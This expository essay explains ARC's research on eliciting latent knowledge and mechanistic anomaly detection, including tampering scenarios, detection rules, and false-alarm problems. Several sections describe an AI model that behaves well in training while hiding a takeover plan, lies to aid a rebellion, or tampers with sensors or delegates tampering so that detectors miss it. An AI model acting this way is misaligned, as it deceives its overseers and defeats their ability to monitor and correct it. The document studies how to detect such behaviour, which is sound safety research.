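In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe the approach they were probably most excited about, though they called it "pretty vague". It starts from the fact that people expect a reporter's answers to be consistent with each other. If the diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, it should usually be there after 11. Both reporters would meet this expectation, but for different reasons.

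The direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect structure in the predictor. For example, one of the predictor's units might be active when the diamond is in the room at minute 10, another when it is there at minute 11, and a large weight might connect the two. The human simulator instead gives consistent answers because it looks for a story that would make sense to a person. If one could trace why the answers fit together, one might be able to tell the two reporters apart.

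Christiano and colleagues suggested searching for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency. Training could then favor simple reasons, or reasons that depend more on facts about the predictor than on facts about the reporter. They could not define a reason, but thought of it roughly as a way of verifying that a model probably has some property. The most basic reason, "just because", is running the model on many inputs and seeing that the property holds. A large weight between two units is a better reason when it explains the property, because a short argument then replaces all those runs.

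Over the following year ARC moved almost entirely to this approach, and in November 2022 Christiano and Xu presented it in a new form. They no longer looked for the reason behind a reporter's consistency. They looked for the reason behind a regularity in the predictor's own output, namely that the diamond stays on camera. ARC's outline has two steps:

1. Find the normal reason why the predictor shows the diamond staying in the vault, using trusted data in which nobody tampers with anything.
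2. When a new plan leads to the same prediction, check whether that reason still applies.

This removes the need for a reporter trained on human answers, and so the risk that the reporter could learn to imitate people. Human judgment is still needed, but only to assemble the trusted data. One reader worried that ARC would need a second AI to inspect the first, and then perhaps a third to inspect the second. Christiano replied that there wasn't supposed to be a second AI. Finding an explanation would be a search problem with verifiable results. In the same comments on ARC's post, he wrote that the team had first tried simple options that avoided the philosophical problems, and had now "given up on the easy outs".

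### What breaks when someone steals the diamond

An image of a diamond is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels. As Xu told Filan, random pixels would never produce it, so its repeated appearance needs an explanation. With several cameras the pattern is even more specific, because their views have to match from every angle and stay the same over time.

ARC wants a *mechanistic* explanation, which accounts for the pattern using the network's weights and the inputs it receives, without mentioning how it was trained. The predictor's training on real videos, in which diamonds stay where they are, also explains the pattern, but it equally explains everything else the predictor does, including its predictions about taped-up photos. In 2022 ARC had no satisfactory definition of a mechanistic explanation, so the argument relies on an intuitive idea of one.

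Suppose the predictor works like a physics simulation. Then the explanation might be that the camera picks up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms, and that the arrangement stays the same from one frame to the next. Now suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a glass fake between two frames. Every pixel stays the same, but the usual explanation doesn't apply, because the arrangement of atoms has changed. The image matches only because the thief studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way.

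It also fails if the thief alters the camera, because the pixels then no longer come from light reflected by the diamond.

A perfect replica, with every atom in the same position as in the original, is a harder test. An explanation that says only that the atoms' arrangement stayed the same would still hold after the swap. ARC answers that the full explanation also covers why the arrangement is stable. The forces between the atoms keep them in place despite small disturbances, but the swap was an enormous disturbance, and it left the arrangement unchanged only because somebody carefully planned it to. So the replica breaks the normal explanation too, provided that the explanation includes why the arrangement is stable.

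Whether that should raise an alarm is a separate question. The owner of a diamond might not mind a perfect replica, but few people would accept a replica of a relative. ARC suggests that if a thief keeps the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one could define this as not stealing it.

ARC also makes the argument without diamonds or human intentions, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A *glider* is a small pattern that moves diagonally by one cell every four steps. One sensor is at position (25, 25) and another is at (75, 75). In the trusted data, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has covered the 50 cells between them. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence, so the readings are identical but the cause is different.

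All of this requires the predictor to represent the difference between a theft and no theft. If it predicts an unchanged picture because pictures rarely change, it uses the same shortcut in both cases, so there is no unusual reason to find.

Ramana Kumar raised a related objection in the comments on ARC's post. A mechanistic explanation describes circuits in the predictor, and these may not correspond to human ideas like "the same object". The circuits might match object permanence only on the trusted data. On a new input, they could produce the same prediction even though the diamond is gone, and the normal explanation would still apply.

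Christiano didn't think this could happen, however alien the predictor's concepts were. He asked for a concrete example, including what would make the diamond look undisturbed and which circuit would cover both that case and the normal one. If the predictor were wrong about what the camera will show, people could correct it with more training. Kumar also suggested that no counterexample was possible even in principle, since the predictor would have to know that the diamond was unsafe while the usual explanation for a safe-looking one still held. If that is right, the argument is irrefutable only because "knowing" and "explanation" are so loosely defined. Christiano agreed that nobody could settle the question confidently without a better notion of explanation.

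### How much of an output the normal reasons cover

ARC states the problem abstractly as working out how much of $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$, the deviation of $f$ from its average on a new input $x^*$, comes from the usual reasons. In the vault example, $f$ could measure how safe the diamond looks in the predicted video.

In the simplest case the reasons just add up. Let $f = a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two independent quantities that the model computes, both with mean 0 on the trusted data. The variance of $a$ is 1 and that of $b$ is 0.0001, so $a$ accounts for 99.99% of the variance of $f$. One could think of $a$ as the diamond's contribution to the picture and $b$ as the contribution of faults in the camera. Now a new input gives $f = 5$, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 4.8$. The share that comes from the usual source is

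$$\frac{a(x^*)}{f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]} = \frac{0.2}{5} = 4\%.$$

The other 96% comes from a source that hardly mattered before.

To compare this with the Mahalanobis distance, we can add a third independent quantity $c$, also with mean 0 and variance 1, that the model computes but $f$ does not use.

| Input | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $f$ | Share from $a$ | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
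| 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 4% | 480 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 | 1 | 4% | 96 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 100% | 50 |

Inputs 1 and 2 have the same extreme output, but only input 1 has it for a new reason. Input 3 has an ordinary output, one standard deviation above the mean, but almost all of it comes from $b$. The distance also catches inputs 1 and 3. However, it makes input 4 look highly suspicious too, even though the change there had no effect on the output. In principle, tracing where the output came from solves the problem that irrelevant directions cause for distance-based detectors.

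Attribution is harder in real networks, which do more than add two numbers. If $f = ab$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, there is no obvious way to divide the resulting 6 between $a$ and $b$. ARC was therefore looking for what it called a nonlinear form of attribution. Even the additive case requires a rule for deciding which sources count as normal, because $b$ varied a little on the trusted data.

### When two reasons look the same from inside

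The example also assumes that someone can see $a$ and $b$ separately. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looked for cases where a function gives the same output for two clearly different reasons but no efficient method can determine which one applies. The closest case he found was a classic test for prime numbers. If $n$ is prime, then $k^n - k$ is divisible by $n$ for every whole number $k$, so the test checks this for a few values of $k$. Nearly all numbers that pass are prime, but a few others, called Carmichael numbers, also pass because of a series of coincidences among their factors.

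The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number with no repeated prime factors passes for every $k$ if each prime factor minus 1 divides the number minus 1. Here 2, 10 and 16 happen to divide 560. A prime's only prime factor is itself, so the condition holds trivially.

Suppose people knew only this test and called any number that passed it prime. If they searched for a prime with a property that is very rare among primes but common among other numbers, they might well find a Carmichael number instead. Searching for plans that keep a diamond on camera could lead to tampering in the same way. For primes, better tests exist that quickly tell them apart from Carmichael numbers, but these tests do not follow from the simple one in any obvious way, and mathematicians did not have them until the 1970s.

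ARC knew of no case where telling the reasons apart was clearly infeasible. But Christiano put only about a 20% chance on some precise version of the claim that different mechanisms can always be distinguished being both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the claim is false, the problem is not limited to MAD, because no efficient reporter could recognise tampering, however it was trained. Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that none of the programme would work.

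### A model that behaves well only in training

In the vault example, the predictor is honest and the danger comes from the plans people select with its help. ARC hoped the same check would also catch a model that is itself dangerous. Its example is a network that predicts videos but whose real goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The network predicts accurately during training because it has worked out that training eliminates inaccurate models. Once in use, it deliberately makes false predictions to help a robot rebellion.

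Both behaviours involve the same parts of the network, including its picture of the world and its planning, but the model's answers vary for different reasons. In training, they vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while the decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Later, they vary with what the model's plan requires people to believe.

Filan made this more concrete with a model that plans to behave well every day until day 50 and then take over. Suppose training covers 40 days and people then use the model for 60. Xu answered that anyone explaining the model's good behaviour in training would find the date check, and would have to include in the explanation that it always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and the explanation no longer holds. The check plays the role of $b$ in the example above, a quantity that barely varies on the trusted data and then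 suddenly determines the output. The detector wouldn't need to recognise the new behaviour as a takeover.

People could then shut the model down and retrain it on the case that raised the alarm. ARC notes that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can tell what the model should have done. It is also debatable whether a model that has been waiting for a chance to act is acting for a new reason when the chance comes. Xu conceded that a detector that reacts to every broken constant would also flag a harmless model trained on data up to 2023 when it first sees the date 2024.

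## The 2022 decision rule and its false alarms

Models encounter many harmless novelties, such as seeing the date 2024 for the first time, and a detector that flagged them all would be useless. The detector needs a way to decide which reasons behind a regularity count as normal. ARC proposed a rule for this in the appendix to its 2022 post. The rule starts from a simplified case in which a regularity has a list of separate reasons and we can calculate how much each contributes.

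In the vault, the regularity is that the diamond looks safe. It could look safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a thief tries and fails, or because someone tampers with the sensors. Tampering is a possible reason even if the trusted data contain no example of it, because the predictor may still give it a small probability. The detector isn't told which reasons are bad. The rule needs only an upper limit on the share of cases they account for together, and people can prepare the trusted data carefully enough to be confident that this share is tiny.

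### The rule in two vaults

The procedure has four steps:

1. Explain the regularity on the trusted data, and find the share $p_k$ of cases that each reason $k$ accounts for.
2. Choose a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the combined share of all bad reasons.
3. Call a set of reasons $S$ *plausibly good* if it accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the regularity:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon) \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

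4. When the diamond looks safe on a new input, work out how much of that appearance each plausibly good set explains. The lowest value is the input's score.

Here a low score is the suspicious one, the reverse of an anomaly score.

If the bad reasons together have a share below $\varepsilon$, the set of all truly good reasons is one of the plausibly good sets. The detector can't identify which one, so it takes the lowest value across all of them. If a diamond looks safe purely because of tampering, the truly good reasons explain none of its apparent safety, and the score is 0. In this simple setting, if the explanation is right and $\varepsilon$ is large enough, tampering can't get through and any mistakes are false alarms.

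If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a plausibly good set has to cover at least 0.999. We can compare two vaults that differ only in how often thieves turn up.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share in vault A | Share in vault B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.9000 | 0.9994 |
| A thief tries and fails | 0.0999 | 0.0005 |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

In vault A, only the full list of reasons and the set of the first two (0.9999) are large enough. The set of the first two explains none of a tampering case, so tampering scores 0 and the rule flags it. Both sets include the failed theft, so it scores 1 and passes.

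In vault B, "nobody tries to steal it" is plausibly good by itself, because it covers 0.9994 of cases. It explains neither a failed theft nor tampering, so both score 0. The defence really does stop the theft, as in vault A, but failed thefts are now rare enough that the rule treats them like tampering.

Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.0003 solves this. The first reason no longer suffices, even with tampering added (0.9995), so every plausibly good set has to include the failed theft. But if $\varepsilon$ drops to 0.00005, below the true share of tampering, only the full list qualifies and tampering passes too. When each case has a single reason, the rule flags every reason with a share of $\varepsilon$ or less. It separates good from bad only if each good reason is more common than all the bad ones combined. Even then, someone has to set $\varepsilon$ between the bad reasons' combined share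 and the rarest good reason's share without knowing which reasons are good.

When several reasons contribute to one case, the score can fall between 0 and 1. Suppose two harmless reasons have shares of 0.0006 each. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a plausibly good set can leave out either of them but not both, so a case scores 0.5 if each reason accounts for half of its safe appearance.

### Which parts of an explanation may be left out

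Because explanations of real networks won't be lists, the general version of the rule uses *sub-explanations*, which keep some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignore the rest. In the comments on ARC's post, Christiano applied this to a model that, like the one waiting for day 50, behaves well only in training. A sub-explanation can treat the model's decision to tell the truth as a constant and still account for everything the model did in training. That sub-explanation fails when the model lies, so the rule flags the output. The rule does this even if the full explanation also covers the lie, because it needs only one sub-explanation that fits the training data but not the new case.

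This gives sub-explanations so much power that choosing them too freely would make the rule worthless. For example, the sub-explanation "nobody tries to steal the diamond, but this doesn't apply to a night exactly like tonight" covers almost all the trusted data and explains nothing about tonight. Anyone could write such an exception for any night, so every input would score 0. ARC wants choosing a sub-explanation to be more like picking terms out of a sum than like training a classifier that can cherry-pick cases. How to do that was an open problem. Christiano listed limiting the number of sub-explanations, so that they don't cause false alarms, among the steps that could fail.

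A similar problem arises without cherry-picking if a regularity really does have a huge number of small reasons. In ARC's example, there are a billion equally important types of object permanence, and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. A set that leaves out any one type is still plausibly good, so when the diamond stays on camera because of type 79,927,168, the rule can't distinguish this from tampering.

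One answer is to make $\varepsilon$ smaller, which requires even cleaner trusted data. Another is to ask the AI for many plans whose reasons are distributed roughly as they are in the trusted data. Leaving out one type of object permanence then loses only a billionth of the batch, but a batch of tampering plans would still score 0.

ARC considers false alarms of this sort mild and very manageable, which is easy to confirm when the list of reasons is short. If there are $N$ separate reasons and the rule flags only those with a share of at most $\varepsilon$, it flags at most $N\varepsilon$ of normal cases. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that limit is 0.3% for three reasons and 100% for a thousand, and ARC suggests in its post that a thousand different heuristics might explain why images don't change over time. Whether the problem stays mild therefore depends on how the explanation of a large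 network divides into separate reasons.

### When the unusual reason is a good one

ARC regarded another kind of false alarm as much more serious. If the trusted data contains no attempted thefts, a failed theft has a share of zero, and no choice of $\varepsilon$ lets it pass while still catching tampering. The rule therefore treats a clever defence that stops a thief the same way as a photo taped over the lens, even if the predictor can accurately model how the defence works.

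How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. If people are monitoring a model for signs of betrayal, they can look more closely at whatever the detector flags, and ARC thought that might be acceptable. In the vault, however, the rule selects plans, and the system doesn't carry out a flagged plan, so it would have to give up its best defence when a thief arrived. ARC accepted that a solution to ELK has to work in new situations, but argued that a system limited to familiar mechanisms could still be superhuman. Such a system might protect the diamond in ways no human could understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera through the same mechanism as before.

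A commenter called Vaniver replied that important cases typically involve doing things for unusual reasons. If an AI invents a cure for a cancer that nobody can treat, the cure can't work "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Vaniver allowed that the answer to "is the patient healthy?" might still have a normal reason behind it, but doubted that this would help with something like designing a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy.

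Christiano answered that the step from the patient's health to a healthy-looking picture has to be the normal one, but the step from treatment to health can be new. This distinction seems right, but the basic rule can't make it because it only checks whether the whole path from cause to picture is familiar. Christiano had a possible remedy, but was less confident in it than in the general direction of research. He thought ELK and deception were hard enough without novel situations, and that anyone was unlikely to be able to say much about those situations before solving the simpler case.

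David Matolcsi, who had worked on the problem at ARC, raised the objection again in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). He imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the thief's, and the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. The trusted data contained no nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could classify this rescue as normal and tampering as anomalous.

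According to Matolcsi, the rest of ARC agreed that a detector based only on a set of examples would raise false alarms in cases like this one. But Matolcsi expected the detector to raise alarms constantly, even for a thief with a slightly different drill, while others thought only stranger cases would set it off.

Under the rule, whether a new type of drill triggers the alarm depends on how finely the explanation divides its reasons. If "a thief tries and fails" is a single reason, the new drill doesn't trigger the alarm. If each type of drill has its own entry, the new type has a share of zero and does trigger it. Matolcsi wasn't sure the disagreement had a definite meaning, because nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

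### Two sensors with a common cause

ARC's 2022 remedy adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. With only a camera, "the normal reason" could refer to any point on the path that leads to the picture, such as the absence of thieves or the presence of the diamond, and nothing singles out the point people care about. The plate adds a second path, and the two paths, traced backwards, first meet at "the diamond is safe", whether nobody tried to steal it or a clever defence stopped the thief. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fool the camera and the plate separately.

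To use this, ARC changes the regularity to be explained to the fact that the camera and the plate both look fine together. As before, the detector considers every sub-explanation that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of this regularity on the trusted data, and looks for the one that explains the least on the new input. But the sub-explanation must now also explain, on the new input, why the camera looks fine and why the plate looks fine, each by itself.

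The clever defence passes even if it was very rare in training. To explain the camera picture, a sub-explanation has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, and to cover the trusted data, it has to include the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement. Together, these links also explain why the sensors agree tonight.

When there is tampering, a sub-explanation can account for the camera and plate readings separately by including the link from tampering to each. It can leave out the link from tampering to the agreement between the readings, because the trusted data can be explained almost as well without it. The agreement then goes unexplained, so the rule flags the case.

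This does what Christiano's answer to Vaniver requires. A new drug would pass if the patient's appearance and a blood test both looked good because the patient was healthy. This also handles the nanobots, but only if the explanation found on the trusted data already links such a defence to the diamond's safety. That is a lot to expect when nanobots never appeared in that data.

The predictor also still has to represent the difference between the diamond and a fake. Otherwise a fake of the right weight would pass, because it produces the expected readings on both sensors through a common cause.

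ARC thought the method looked plausible for the simple kinds of explanation it was studying at the time, but it mostly set the idea aside because the details depended on how explanations and attribution would eventually work.

### Tampering that stops halfway

Matolcsi describes a later proposal, which may have grown out of the two-sensor idea. It relies on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to leave the sensors disagreeing, whereas a half-finished defence just fails. For example, a defence might need both a locked door and a locked window to keep a thief out, while a tampering plan might put a photo over each of two cameras after the diamond has gone.

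| Plan | Both actions | First action only | Second action only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door, lock the window | both cameras show the diamond | both show an empty vault | both show an empty vault |
| Cover camera 1, cover camera 2 | both cameras show the diamond | only camera 1 shows it | only camera 2 shows it |

A detector could therefore delete parts of a proposed plan, use the predictor to determine what the cameras would show, and reject the plan if any shortened version produced inconsistent camera views. This test does not depend on whether the plan is novel. If a plan uses a swarm of friendly nanobots to save the diamond, for example, deleting half of them might cause the diamond to be lost, but the camera views would be consistent whether it was lost or saved.

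Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and might be useful in some cases, but has four objections. The least troubling is that a long plan has too many subsets of actions to try them all. A plan with 40 actions has $2^{40}$ subsets, about a trillion. Matolcsi expects an efficient search to avoid this problem. In the table, for instance, removing one action at a time is enough.

A more serious problem can occur when a thief tries to take the diamond and cover all the cameras, and the AI defends both. With half of the AI's actions deleted, some cameras are undefended and the thief covers them. The cameras may then disagree, in which case the detector rejects an honest plan. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

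The test can also miss real tampering if the AI delegates the work. If it hires people to cover the cameras, or builds another AI to do it, deleting some of its own actions probably leaves the helpers doing either the whole job or none of it, and the cameras agree either way. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. One could then delete "the hired people will cover camera 2" and see the inconsistency. But the explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the predicted picture would stay consistent without them.

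The first post in the same series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), raises a broader version of the worry about delegation. If the explanation of a plan's success is just that the helpers pursue the goal they were given, it doesn't show whether they use legitimate means. In a 2026 reply, a recently returned ARC researcher, apparently Christiano, agreed that even an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds, and that ARC's programme doesn't guarantee it would succeed.

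Matolcsi's remaining objection is that nobody knows how to carry out the proposal, or why it needs ARC's theory of explanations. Researchers can already delete random parts of a model's input, or add noise to its activations, and watch for signs of deception. Matolcsi considers such experiments, sometimes called "getting the AI drunk", very promising. A theory of explanations might offer a more principled way to choose what to delete, but Matolcsi knew of no attempt to work this out. The proposal felt to Matolcsi like an afterthought, added once ARC realised that its original plan would fail on novel events.

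### A slow model as the standard

ARC often studied an easier problem called *safe distillation*, which avoids the question of what counts as an unusual reason. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes safe distillation as a variant of MAD for cases where a formal specification defines what the model ought to report.

In Matolcsi's version, the specification is a slow model $T$ that people trust. They train a faster and smarter model $U$ to give the same answers, but worry that $U$ behaves well only during training. An anomaly is any case where $U$'s answer differs from the one $T$ would have given. A novel action, such as a nanobot defence, is therefore fine if $T$ would have approved it. This definition also avoids the question of whether a scheming model acts for a new reason when it turns on people.

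Running $T$ every time would settle the matter, but it takes too long. People could run it on one answer in a hundred, but a single betrayal could be enough, and they would miss it 99 times out of 100. The detector therefore has to be about as fast as $U$. Matolcsi sees no obvious reason why this would be impossible. Since $U$ learned to solve the same problems as $T$, some part of $U$ should contain the information needed to predict $T$'s answer.

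Finding that part is difficult. The rough plan was to match circuits in $U$ with steps in $T$ that play the same role. Matolcsi doubts that such matches exist, and gives chess as an extreme example. Let $U$ be a strong chess network and $T$ the minimax algorithm, which works out every possible continuation of the game. With 30 possible moves per turn, looking even ten turns ahead means examining $30^{10}$, or roughly 590 trillion, lines of play. The two often choose the same move, but it's hard to imagine which of the network's activations could correspond to which parts of that calculation.

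Matolcsi thinks more realistic cases are little better. $T$ might reason in long written chains of thought while $U$ answers in a single pass through the network. If either can search the web, their agreement also depends partly on what is on the web.

The definition works best when there is only one acceptable answer. In a chess position with two equally good moves, $U$ could pick one and $T$ the other without anything being wrong, which would be another false alarm. Matolcsi avoids this by assuming that both models only sort inputs into two classes. $T$ also has to be capable of solving the task, so the approach doesn't help with plans that no trusted model could judge even with unlimited time.

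Christiano has since suggested a way to handle the chess case without matching any circuits. In a discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026), he wrote that a good explanation of a chess network has to capture how trying leads to winning. Anyone who used the explanation to estimate the network's chance of winning would therefore get a lower number in games where the network wasn't trying, even though nothing in the explanation would label it as not trying. This would hold however unfamiliar the network's methods were. ARC can't yet do this, and in the same discussion Christiano conceded that it could not fully explain even the simplest networks.

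### From unusual reasons to expected outcomes

ARC recommended Matolcsi's critical posts on its own blog. In a reply to the first post, a member of the ARC team named false alarms in MAD as one of the three biggest objections, and added that Christiano still seemed to think all three could be resolved. This researcher saw the main aim as a theory of explanation that works on neural networks, and MAD as a proof of concept that ARC might revise.

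By 2026 the problem had fallen further in ARC's priorities. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's personal view, describes MAD as an optional part of the programme that is mostly set aside for now. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano likewise wrote that ARC had recently spent little time on using the causes of regularities to train models, because finding explanations was probably the harder part.

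Christiano now proposes detecting a takeover attempt by estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. This avoids the false alarms that worried Vaniver and Matolcsi, because an investigation of the nanobot rescue would find the diamond in its place. The method fails if the AI takes over so thoroughly that even an investigation would find nothing wrong. For that case, he wrote, people would still have to work out how to refer to the causes of their observations rather than to the observations themselves.

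## 2022 to 2026: attempts to define an explanation

ARC's decision rule requires knowing how much of a regularity each reason accounts for. In 2022 nobody could calculate this for a neural network, because nobody had defined what an explanation of a network is. Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed a starting point in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which came out in the same month as the post on MAD.

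They were dissatisfied with the two existing ways of learning about a model without running it on examples. Interpretability research aims to make the model understandable to people, which may be impossible for some models. Formal verification aims for a proof that a computer can check, but a proof requires complete certainty, and even simple facts about small networks may have no proof. They wanted arguments that a computer could check but that only had to support a best guess.

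### Assume independence, then correct

Suppose one unit in the image classifier responds to wings and another responds to tail fins, and each is active on 10% of pictures. Without any information about how the two are related, the natural guess is that both are active on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, of pictures. Treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection is called the *presumption of independence*.

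Now someone points out that both units get much of their input from the same earlier unit, which gives them a *covariance* of 0.05. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Let $X$ be 1 when the wing unit is active and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for the tail unit. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + \operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06.$$

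The estimate rises from 1% to 6%. Chance accounts for one percentage point, and the shared input accounts for the other five. On this approach, an explanation is roughly the list of connections that someone has to point out for the estimate to be correct.

Mathematicians often reason like this. A random number up to $N$ is prime with a probability of about $1/\ln N$, so if $x$ and $x+2$ were unrelated, both would be prime with a probability of about $1/(\ln N)^2$. That suggests roughly one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same argument gives the same estimate for $x$ and $x+1$, which is badly wrong because one of them is always even. Accounting for this lowers the estimate to zero. For $x$ and $x+2$, the same consideration raises the estimate, because if one is odd, so is the other. All the known corrections together raise the original estimate for $x$ and $x+2$ by about 30%.

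Christiano and colleagues call such a procedure a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\pi$ and returns a best guess, $G(Y \mid \pi)$. They list six properties a reasonable estimator should have. For instance, the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

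No method can guarantee that every valid argument improves the estimate, so they did not require this. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ raises the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone can deliberately choose arguments that mislead in this way, and letting two sides argue against each other doesn't reliably prevent it. This is closely related to the problem with cherry-picked sub-explanations. It matters for MAD because a search has to find the explanation, and the search may favor arguments that happen to give the desired answer.

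### Why counting is not enough

Running the network on a few thousand pictures would show how often both units are active. Christiano and colleagues agree that a test on a thousand random inputs is more convincing than a heuristic argument, since the argument may leave something out. But the test doesn't show why the result holds, and it would work just as well on a program that someone had deliberately made incomprehensible.

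They call the first kind of reasoning *inductive* and the second *deductive*. MAD needs deductive reasoning, because if all one knows is that the diamond stayed on camera in every trusted case, the only thing to check on a new input is whether the diamond is still on camera. They couldn't define the distinction precisely. Prohibiting randomness wouldn't be enough, because one could test the program on a fixed list of random-looking inputs and learn no more about how it works.

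### From one layer to the next

The same procedure can follow quantities through a whole computation. The paper illustrates this with a small circuit of logic gates that has three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1. Assuming independence throughout gives each gate a probability of 3/8, and the output a probability of

$$\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{3}{8} = \tfrac{30}{64} \approx 47\%.$$

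The true figure is 25%, because the two gates share an input and tend to agree.

*Covariance propagation* corrects for connections like this by tracking how each pair of quantities varies together. In a neural network, one starts with the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the inputs. Multiplying by a matrix of weights $W$ changes them to

$$\mu' = W\mu, \qquad \Sigma' = W \Sigma W^{\top},$$

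and this step is exact. Next, the network applies an *activation function* to each number, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here one pretends that the numbers follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu'$ and covariance $\Sigma'$, and calculates the means and covariances that the ReLU would then produce. Repeating these two steps for each layer gives an estimate of the average output without running a single input through the network.

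Suppose two units both compute $\max(x, 0)$ on an input $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit's output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. A final unit subtracts one output from the other and applies a ReLU, so its output is always 0. If we track only means and variances, the difference seems to have a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68, and we estimate the average final output as 0.33. If we also track the covariance, which is 0.34, the variance is 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.34 = 0, and we get the correct average of 0.

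Some connections don't show up in any pair. Let $X$ and $Y$ each be 1 or −1 at random, and let $Z = XY$. Any two of the three are independent, so all covariances are zero, but the product $XYZ$ is always 1. *Cumulants* extend covariance to larger groups to record such connections. The first-order cumulant $\kappa(X)$ is the mean, and the second-order cumulant $\kappa(X,Y)$ is the covariance. The third-order one is whatever these leave unexplained about the average product of three quantities:

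$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[XYZ] ={}& \kappa(X)\kappa(Y)\kappa(Z) + \kappa(X)\kappa(Y,Z) + \kappa(Y)\kappa(X,Z) \\ &+ \kappa(Z)\kappa(X,Y) + \kappa(X,Y,Z).\end{aligned}$$

In the example, every term except the last is 0, so $\kappa(X,Y,Z) = 1$. *Cumulant propagation* carries these numbers from layer to layer in the same way as covariances.

There are too many cumulants to track them all. A layer with 256 units has about 65,000 ordered pairs of units and nearly 17 million ordered triples. The arguments given to the estimator could therefore be advice about which cumulants matter, and the estimator would treat the rest as zero.

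That assumption can produce impossible results. In one of the paper's examples, five quantities each have variance 1, and neighbouring ones have a covariance of 0.9. Treating the other covariances as zero gives $y_1 - y_2 + y_3 - y_4 + y_5$ a variance of 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, but a variance can't be negative. In this case, one can sensibly repair the estimate by assuming that the covariance is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, which gives a variance of about 1. But ARC had no repair that worked in general, and the paper presents cumulant propagation as an inadequate first attempt.

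### Redwood's alternative: swap the activations

In December 2022 Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published *causal scrubbing*, a more experimental way to judge explanations. In this method, an explanation is a hypothesis about which parts of the network matter and what information each part carries. To test it, researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true, then check whether the network behaves as before.

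Suppose the hypothesis is that the classifier recognises airplanes only by their wings. For each airplane picture, one replaces the activations of the wing units with those from another picture that has wings, and all other activations with those from randomly chosen pictures. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still say "airplane". Researchers can express the result as the share of the network's performance that survives. If its error measure is normally 0.2, rises to 2.2 when everything is random, and is 0.6 after the swaps, the hypothesis accounts for

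$$\frac{2.2 - 0.6}{2.2 - 0.2} = 80\%$$

of the performance.

One could use this to detect mechanistic anomalies. If the wing hypothesis holds on the trusted data, replacing the activations of the units that respond to the checkerboard patch shouldn't change the labels there. On the frog with the patch, replacing them would change the label, which shows that the network chose it for a different reason.

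Causal scrubbing works on today's networks. Its weakness from ARC's point of view is that it measures behaviour on samples, so it is a partly inductive test. It can also accept a wrong hypothesis, for example if two mistakes in the hypothesis cancel out. The hypothesis that every detail of every input matters always scores 100%, because it permits no swaps. A good definition needs to penalise explanations that merely restate everything.

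### Counting the surprise

In 2024, ARC suggested such a penalty, called *surprise accounting*. It adds the number of bits needed to state the explanation to the number of bits of surprise that remain in the network's behaviour given the explanation. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit.

Suppose a network correctly classifies each of 1,000 trusted photographs by whether it contains an airplane. The numbers assigned to the explanations below are invented to show how the calculation works.

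| Explanation | Bits to state it | Chance it gives each correct answer | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A list of all the answers | 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 1,000 |
| How the network uses wings | 50 | 99% | 14 | 64 |
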